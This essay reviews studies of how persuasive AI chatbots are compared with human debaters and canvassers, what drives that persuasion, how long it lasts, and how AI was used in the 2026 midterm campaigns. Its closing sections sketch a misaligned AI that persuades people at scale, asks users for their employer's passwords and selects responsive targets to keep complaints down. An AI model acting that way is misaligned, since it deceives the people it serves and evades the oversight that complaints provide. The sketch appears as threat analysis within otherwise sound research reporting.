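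### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the AI persuaders and told them to argue with facts and evidence.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers. To find better ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and used 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, had three weeks' notice, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm,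 who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

The humans had a financial incentive to try hard. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI. Matching the AI would have earned them £15 per conversation, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

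| Human persuaders | Movement in participants' views (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. These models are strong persuaders by the definition given at the start, at least when typing to strangers. But they are nowhere near having Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, since most people who opposed a proposal before talking to the AI did not support it afterwards.

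The debaters did only about a point better than the tournament winners. The researchers could not detect any difference in ability between individual debaters, though with about 18 conversations each they could easily have missed a modest one. The largest estimated effect for any individual was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same experiments.

The contest did put the humans at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI, which also kept debaters from pasting in arguments they had prepared in advance. Canvassers had to type, although they are used to talking to people. All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A doctor messaging a patient, or someone messaging a friend, might do much better.

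### Why the AI won

The most obvious difference was how much the AI wrote. It sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to send a reply of 54 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to improve the humans. They invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 points in the table compare them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

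The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The researchers think the number of checkable claims explains this. A checkable claim is a statement someone could look up, such as that rents in Leeds rose by a tenth last year. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders.

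Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to write like a human, participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learnt about 12 points lower out of 100. They rated how well they felt it understood them only about 7 points lower.

Besides changing the number of claims, the restriction made people wait a minute and a half for each short reply, which may have irritated them or given them time to think of objections. And even if the claims made the difference, it isn't clear why. Each one might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would make them easier to exploit, because a persuader could win them over with padding.

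Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 AI models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues, and compared eight sets of instructions for the models. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and exchanging personal stories.

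But the instruction to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave models the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. They measured the share of people on the chatbot's side of an issue, so a point here means one more person in every hundred. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which covered the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants.

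| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +17.4 | +20.3 |
| GPT-5 | +20.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | +15.9 | +13.6 |
| Grok 4 | +10.4 | +13.7 |

Most of these differences are small compared with their uncertainty, but the fall for GPT-5 is large, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, showed a similar fall in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues had an AI rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 conversations. Urging people to act, for example by ringing their representative, was associated with more persuasion, but heavier use of sources and numbers was not. The chatbots may have urged action because people had already started to agree.

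Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, and they rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims. So their results make the explanation less general but don't refute it. The quantity of information AI gave is probably a large part of why it was more persuasive than people who had to type, but giving more information doesn't make every model more persuasive.

### Whether people noticed false claims

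In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with how much people's views changed, and people felt they had learnt as much from the inaccurate ones. If people had been checking what they heard, the false claims should have persuaded them less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

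This weakens the hope that open vigilance will filter out falsehoods. It is less of a problem for the theory itself, because participants had little information to use in any of Mercier's three checks. A participant who had no idea how long hospital waiting times were could not compare a figure for them with her own beliefs. She also knew nothing about the source. Weighing the argument would not expose a false statistic either, because it supports a conclusion just as logically as a true one.

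The results also do not show that people will believe anything. Most of the false claims were probably ordinary errors, such as an exaggerated percentage, rather than wild inventions that would have contradicted what participants knew. In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information. It made slightly more false claims than a version told to use facts, but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on that project, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

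Making a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A model that has to keep producing claims probably runs short of good ones. Developers can reduce the inaccuracy, since some models in the later experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. But they have little reason to do so when listeners can't spot the errors.

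### Size, training and personal data

*The Levers* also tested several common ideas about what would make AI more persuasive, including that bigger models will be much better at it. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, were 3.5 points apart. They differed in their post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learnt from a huge body of text.

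The researchers then used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would move a person most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this second model ranked highest. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a fairly strong persuader without a large company's permission or safeguards. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading companies' models.

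This is a small version of the practice that Kokotajlo and Barnes imagined. Barnes had in mind 30 million conversations, more than 500 times as many as the researchers used, so the result does not show how well the approach could work at that scale.

So far there is little sign of the gains Kokotajlo also expected from finding exactly the right message for each person. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the people they were talking to, including their initial opinions and reasons and, in some versions, their age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A system that had talked with someone for months might do better than one given a short list of facts about them.

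Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive AI they could build, combining everything that worked, would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. They tested models available up to May 2025. AI has since become far more capable at most tasks, but its persuasiveness may not have improved as much. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points. When other researchers used the same instructions in July 2026 with a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it moved people 12.6 points, even though they had chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade. The two experiments measured the effect differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a limit to how far this kind of conversation can move people.

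### Voters and campaign adverts

People usually know more about the candidates in a national election than about a policy proposal, so it should be harder to change their minds about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the top two candidates.

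*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which more than 2,000 Americans each talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who preferred the other candidate moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved least because they had already been arguing about Trump for nine years.

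The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so its effect did not depend on surprise. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful.

Lin and colleagues reported that conversations with AI had larger effects than typical video adverts. But their figures for adverts came from earlier studies with different participants, who may have responded differently. Chen and colleagues tested both in one experiment. A campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI models raised it by 20.3.

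Only months earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by some of the same researchers, had found that an older Claude model did no better than adverts. The later study attributes the change to more capable models, which is evidence against a ceiling. But a conversation of seven exchanges takes far longer than a 30-to-60-second video, and a campaign that could get several minutes of a voter's attention could show her several adverts instead.

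### From opinions to actions

An AI that changes people's opinions does not necessarily win their votes or money. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, which involved 14,779 people, talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

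The eight strategies in the second experiment show the mismatch between opinions and signatures described earlier. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight for getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. A version that could mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

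So the number of claims may explain how AI changes opinions but not how it gets people to act. None of the eight strategies failed, which suggests that technique matters less for action than getting someone into the conversation. An AI could therefore be a much better debater than any human without being much better at collecting signatures.

The fourth experiment in the series with debaters and canvassers tested whether AI was better than professionals at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, for which their firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

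Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did (by 6 percentage points), but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which suggests it did more than present facts.

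The experiment is good evidence that AI can beat professionals at persuading people by text to make small donations, but much weaker evidence that it could get someone to hand over her savings. Participants could lose at most £1, and it is easy to give away part of a bonus you have just received. The donations also weren't against anyone's interests, since the charity was real and many people were glad to give.

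### How long the effects last

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, though the true figure could be from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI gave no more of it than the other participants.

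The effect usually fades over several months. In *The Levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found about a third left after more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. In the later experiments, only about a seventh remained after five to ten months. But the effect of Costello's conversations about conspiracy theories had not faded after two months.

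The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did, which is slightly reassuring about how it persuades people. Psychologists have found that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people with text, its effect should have disappeared sooner.

Because the effect fades, a campaign could talk to people in the last week before an election. Barnes's answer to the fading was an AI that people keep coming back to, but these experiments do not show whether a tenth conversation would add to the effect of the first or just bore people.

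### Labels, disclosures and warnings

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Disclosure would weaken AI persuasion if people discounted what machines told them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of earlier research, found mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, while other studies found little or no such effect.

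Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed Americans short AI-written arguments about policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved views by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that the study had 1,601 participants and that the result hardly varied with party, education or familiarity with AI.

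People may need to know what a chatbot has been instructed to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a GPT-5.6 Terra chatbot from an unnamed campaign. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent notice that it was an AI, and some saw both the notice and the chatbot's actual instructions. These included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

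| What participants saw | Movement towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A label saying it was an AI | 13.1 |
| The label, its aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, and about three in ten of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People who learnt the chatbot's aim, and that it had been ordered to conceal it, were moved half as much. They argued back more and thought the conversation was more manipulative, though they were hardly any angrier. Since they learnt both facts at once, the experiment cannot show which one made them more resistant.

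A warning about AI persuasion may work without describing the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that someone can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

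The reduction in persuasion was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale, partly because opinions on some topics had not moved much to begin with. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, two research groups in different countries found that the chatbot's effect on opinions fell by about half when people thought about its motives.

Maynard and Mercier would both expect this, since a warning gives people a reason to doubt the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions in conversation, it was less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased, even though it was arguing for what most economists believe. Suspicion can therefore make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

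Disclosure can't be relied on, because a dishonest campaign will not admit what its chatbot is for. A general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty, but people may stop noticing it after seeing it many times. Half of the effect also survived in both studies, though that falls far short of the lasting trust that Barnes's highly competent persuader would need.

### Whether people resent AI campaigning

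Campaigns might still avoid persuasive chatbots if using them made voters angry. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to contact them about an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether a human or a chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

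People in both countries thought it less acceptable for a chatbot to contact them, by just over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Open attempts to persuade were about as unpopular as the use of AI, and made people feel much more strongly that someone was threatening their freedom to make up their own minds.

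However, people were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human. They may have been curious, or found it easier to argue with something they could not offend. In Britain, people who normally avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of a chatbot. So resentment might lose a campaign some goodwill but few conversations, though nobody in this survey had to start a conversation.

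### What paid volunteers can show

Almost everyone in the persuasion experiments had signed up for paid surveys. The main comparison, between human and AI persuaders, still holds because both faced the same kind of people under the same conditions. The fee also doesn't explain why participants kept talking. In *The Levers*, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes.

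But people who volunteer for studies have already agreed to listen. Someone who deletes campaign messages unread would never see the AI's arguments. Participants in the experiments also didn't hear from the other side after talking to the AI. In an election they would, and perhaps from the other side's chatbot too.

An AI could move a whole electorate much less than it moved the people in the experiments. Suppose it moves everyone who talks to it by 13 points, as it did there, but only one voter in twenty agrees to talk. The electorate's average opinion moves by about two-thirds of a point. If the conversations take place many months before the vote and the effect fades as it did in the experiments, about a tenth of a point is left on polling day.

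## Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

Political campaigns show how much human persuaders achieve when nobody pays the audience to listen. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 40 earlier field experiments and nine new ones in which American campaigns contacted voters in person, by phone or by post. Their best estimate was that this contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in a general election. The average was about zero in both the earlier experiments and the new ones.

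Campaign contact persuaded some people when it came months before election day, but the effect faded before they voted. It also worked in a few races where a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might object to them. Campaigns had more success in primaries and referendums, where people cannot simply follow their party.

Unanswered doors and phones only partly explain why campaign visits and calls change so few votes. Several of the experiments compared people who had opened the door or answered the phone, and even they rarely changed their vote. By October most Americans know which party they prefer, and a few minutes with a stranger add little to what they have already heard.

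Political adverts have small effects even on people who watch them. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments in which 34,000 Americans watched either campaign adverts or something unrelated. On average, an advert moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1 point out of 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance.

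Bailey and Torres estimate that the chatbot favouring Kamala Harris had about four times the effect of an average advert from the 2016 and 2020 elections, but adverts have such a small effect that this is still only about 4 points. An advert can also reach people who would never agree to a six-minute conversation.

Advertising can also slightly affect who votes. In 2020 a campaign spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Donald Trump. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied 2 million voters in five swing states, comparing those randomly selected to receive the adverts with those who were not. The adverts had no detectable effect on turnout overall, but raised it by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden.

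Conversations can still change minds outside a survey. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that canvassers in Miami made residents less prejudiced against transgender people by talking with them at their doors for about ten minutes, and that the effect lasted at least three months. The residents could change their minds without abandoning their party, so an AI may have more influence on subjects that party loyalty has not already settled.

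### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that behaved normally until an economic policy came up naturally, then argued against the user's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

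Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the conversation.

The open conversation had a large effect, so the participants were not unusually stubborn, and an AI could persuade them when it had their attention. The hidden persuader must have had a small effect because it had too few chances to argue, or because it argued less effectively when it had the chance.

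If everyone who raised the policy with the hidden persuader moved as far as people did in the open conversation, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of users raised it. If most users did raise it, the hidden arguments must have been far weaker than the open ones. A few sentences slipped into an answer about mortgages might contain too few facts to persuade anyone.

If the explanation is that the chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade people, it might have more influence over things they ask about every week, such as their health or what to buy. If the explanation is that hidden arguments are weak, more opportunities might not increase its influence much.

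Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's study is the best evidence so far on hidden political persuasion in everyday use, but it covers one economic policy, one custom-built chatbot and eight weeks. The chatbot also argued against views people already held, which is probably harder than giving them a first opinion.

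The comparison may also overstate the advantage of the open conversation. That conversation took place after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had little time to fade, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, and chance can easily produce a gap of 0.034 between groups that small. The true effect of the hidden persuasion could be zero, or perhaps two or three times the estimate.

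### Slant that nobody asked for

A chatbot can also influence people when nobody has told it to. In a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had people read summaries of historical events that an AI had written without being told to persuade. The slant in the summaries still affected readers' opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI also shifted opinions when it had no instruction to persuade. People who initially disagreed with this version of the AI moved more than those who already agreed.

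Participants in these studies read or listened because researchers asked them to, so the objection to the other survey experiments applies here too. But it is weaker for a history summary than for a campaign message, because a student who asks a chatbot about a strike in 1919 will read the answer and has no particular reason to treat it as an argument.

Slight slants appear in the answers ChatGPT gives people in their own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes an audit in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers sent the same election questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states, both with and without the chatbot's memory of each user. Two other AI models then rated how far each answer favoured one party.

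The answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. On a seven-point scale, switching memory on changed an answer's slant by only about 0.1 points more than asking the same question twice did. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. A shift this small is unlikely to change anyone's political views, and it would tend to confirm what users already thought.

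### AI in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that the campaigns load a chatbot with approved material and tell it how to engage people. It can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

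Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the exchange for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand people targeted, and an hour of texting may contain only a few messages. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry had expected such low engagement and considered campaign texts a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

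Campaigns spent more than $187 million on close to 300 adverts made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. These figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, and are reported in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

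Many of these adverts were deliberately absurd. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the adverts that work are often true stories told by real people. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Texas, remembered noticing that some adverts were fake, but he could not recall any of their details. He took the use of AI as a sign that the campaign did not care about what it was making.

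The failure of the AI adverts is weak evidence about chatbots, because viewers can tell that an obviously artificial video was cheap to make, while a chatbot's fluent prose gives no such sign. The adverts may also stop failing. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI adverts from others.

Foreign governments also struggled to find an audience. CNA reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X to target American, Israeli and French elections. More than 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts got attention mostly from within their own circles. Tadepalli notes that in earlier operations that OpenAI exposed, some propagandists used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

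These cases show that AI does not bring propagandists readers, but the cases are not a fair sample of foreign operations, because investigators are most likely to catch the clumsy ones. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may be discovered only much later, and that the targets have an incentive to keep quiet.

### Why the result cannot settle the matter

Tadepalli treats the election result as evidence that AI persuasion doesn't work. He argues that since Republicans bought most of the AI adverts, they should have done better than the polls predicted if the adverts had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

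But Democrats were using AI too. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that El-Sayed, who won, had paid $170,000 to a company whose AI texts with voters. It would be equally unjustified to use Tadepalli's reasoning to credit chatbots with the Democrats' unexpected strength. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed in a four-point error.

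An election result is weak evidence of whether the adverts worked. In the Republican primary for a Senate seat in Texas, an advert supporting Ken Paxton used AI to show his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, his campaign and its supporters made several AI adverts about the Democrat, James Talarico, and Paxton lost. Voters had many other reasons for both decisions, and nobody knows how Paxton would have done without the adverts.

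A field experiment could settle the question for a single campaign, if it let chance decide which voters received its chatbot's texts.

### How many votes a texting campaign might change

Vector Political, a firm that runs AI text conversations for campaigns, had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News. That is roughly 1.2 conversations for every hundred texts.

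To estimate the votes changed, multiply four numbers:

votes changed = texts sent × share that lead to a conversation × share of those people who switch × share of the effect left on election day

For the share who switch, David Rand gave a figure in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in 25 American participants in the chatbot experiment before the 2024 election changed how they said they would vote. About a third of the effect on the Americans was left after a month. For conversations held a month before an election, the estimate is therefore:

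3,000,000 × 1.17% × 4% × 33% ≈ 470 votes

This estimate is probably too high. People in the experiment spent about six minutes with an AI that was trying to change their minds, while some campaign chatbots only ask voters what they care about. People who reply to a campaign may also already support it. The estimate doesn't depend on whether some voters received several texts, because the number of conversations stays the same.

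The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Votes changed |
|---|---|
| None | 470 |
| The effect does not fade | 1,400 |
| One in ten people switch, as in Canada and Poland | 1,200 |
| Everyone who has a conversation switches | 11,700 |
| Ten times as many texts | 4,700 |
| 8% of texts lead to a conversation | 3,200 |
| 40% of texts lead to a conversation | 16,000 |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but they differ in how much they could grow. Preventing the effect from fading can only triple the result. A persuader that permanently converted everyone it talked to would still win only 35,000 votes from 3 million texts. A campaign has the most to gain from increasing the share of people who talk, which could in principle grow more than eightyfold.

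AI makes the conversation itself very cheap, but finding people willing to have it still costs money. Simon cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching people is included. Traditional campaign methods cost $100, so the saving is only about a quarter to a half.

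To match Chen's estimate, the texting campaign in the example would have to spend between about $22,000 and $35,000 on all 3 million texts and the conversations that followed, or roughly a cent per text. Campaigns usually pay a few cents. The $100 for traditional methods also seems too low for a general election, since Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact changed no votes. Chen and colleagues tested an older model, so a more persuasive one might now lower the cost, but a campaign would still have to pay to find people who will listen.

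### Whether attention will stay scarce

Simon argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part, and that it is much harder to get people's attention and then change an opinion they have already formed.

Tadepalli adds that volunteers probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly. This part of his argument is weaker, because chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though by less than among others. The reply rates and Kalla's trial better support his point about attention. He leaves out AI systems that control what a platform shows people, because he is writing about persuasion by direct communication.

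The main reply to both writers is that a persuader does not need to seek attention if people come to it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He described his principles, asked about immigration and compared the candidates race by race. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor offices that get little news coverage. Voters know less about these races, so the same answer could influence them more than it would in a presidential election.

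According to the Princeton audit, between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey asks. The table used these figures as the share of texts that lead to a conversation, to show what a persuader could gain from that much attention. They are not forecasts, because looking up a polling station is very different from discussing whom to vote for.

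A Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly found that 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Anthropic's Claude did so in 40%.

The Princeton researchers found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers from ChatGPT. They sent fixed questions, whereas people in the Yale study could talk back and forth and explain what they wanted. A chatbot may help a user by naming the candidate closest to her stated views. But the Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, and a user who knows little about the race could not easily tell.

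The company that owns a chatbot can also change what all its users see at once. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated the Princeton audit about a week after the vote. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, but afterwards none did. The change shows how quickly the sources behind millions of answers can shift without any user choosing it, though it may have an innocent explanation, since people need less help with voting once an election is over.

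This makes the 1-point effect in Kalla's trial harder to dismiss. Moving every user of a chatbot by 1 point changes as many minds as moving one user in twenty by 20 points. A campaign that texts strangers struggles to get one in twenty to talk, while a chatbot's owner already reaches all of its users. But the owner would have to keep up the deception on a politically sensitive subject and risk a scandal for a small gain.

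Outsiders can also reach these users by influencing the chatbot's sources. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board in the Denver area. Chatbots seemed to have no information about his race. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that it would list the race. Hindustan Times also reports that the cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers to get chatbots to give favourable coverage.

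Competition might limit all of these methods, as it does when both parties advertise on the same television channel. But rival persuaders cancel each other out only if they reach the same people with about equal force, and someone who always asks the same chatbot may never see a competitor's answer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could target a person's allies and the social media they see, so avoiding AI would not be enough to escape its influence. That scenario assumes a system far more capable and more widely trusted than the chatbots in the midterms.

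Rivals may argue for the same thing. AI companies competing for the same customers could all gain from persuading them that AI needs less regulation, whereas two parties competing for the same seat have opposite interests.

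## Whether influencing a few people would be enough

A campaign that moves the average voter by a tenth of a point has achieved very little, but a fraudster needs only a few people with savings to believe him. A sect can survive on a few hundred devoted members, and an AI system that recruited human helpers might need only one person to open a bank account for it.

An average can hide people like these. If a group's average rating rises by 1 point out of 100, everyone may have moved by 1 point, or one person in a hundred may have gone from complete opposition to complete support while nobody else moved. The second result would be far more useful to someone recruiting for a violent group. The hoaxer who phoned restaurants posing as a police officer could do terrible harm even if most managers hung up.

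### One in ten thousand

Suppose an AI system with 100 million users asks each of them for something they ought to refuse, such as their employer's passwords, and one in ten thousand agrees:

people persuaded = 100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000

This assumes that the AI has a proper conversation with every user, that all users are as easy to persuade as the group used to measure the rate, and that nobody stops the AI before it finishes. The last assumption is the least realistic. Nearly 100 million people would have refused the request. If one in a thousand of them complained, the company would receive about 100,000 complaints, ten for each person persuaded.

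A careful persuader would approach fewer people. Suppose half of the 10,000 are among the million users the AI judges most responsive, based on their past conversations.

| Whom the AI approaches | People persuaded | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 million users | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| One million users at random | 100 | 1,000 |
| The million it judges most responsive | 5,000 | 1,000 |

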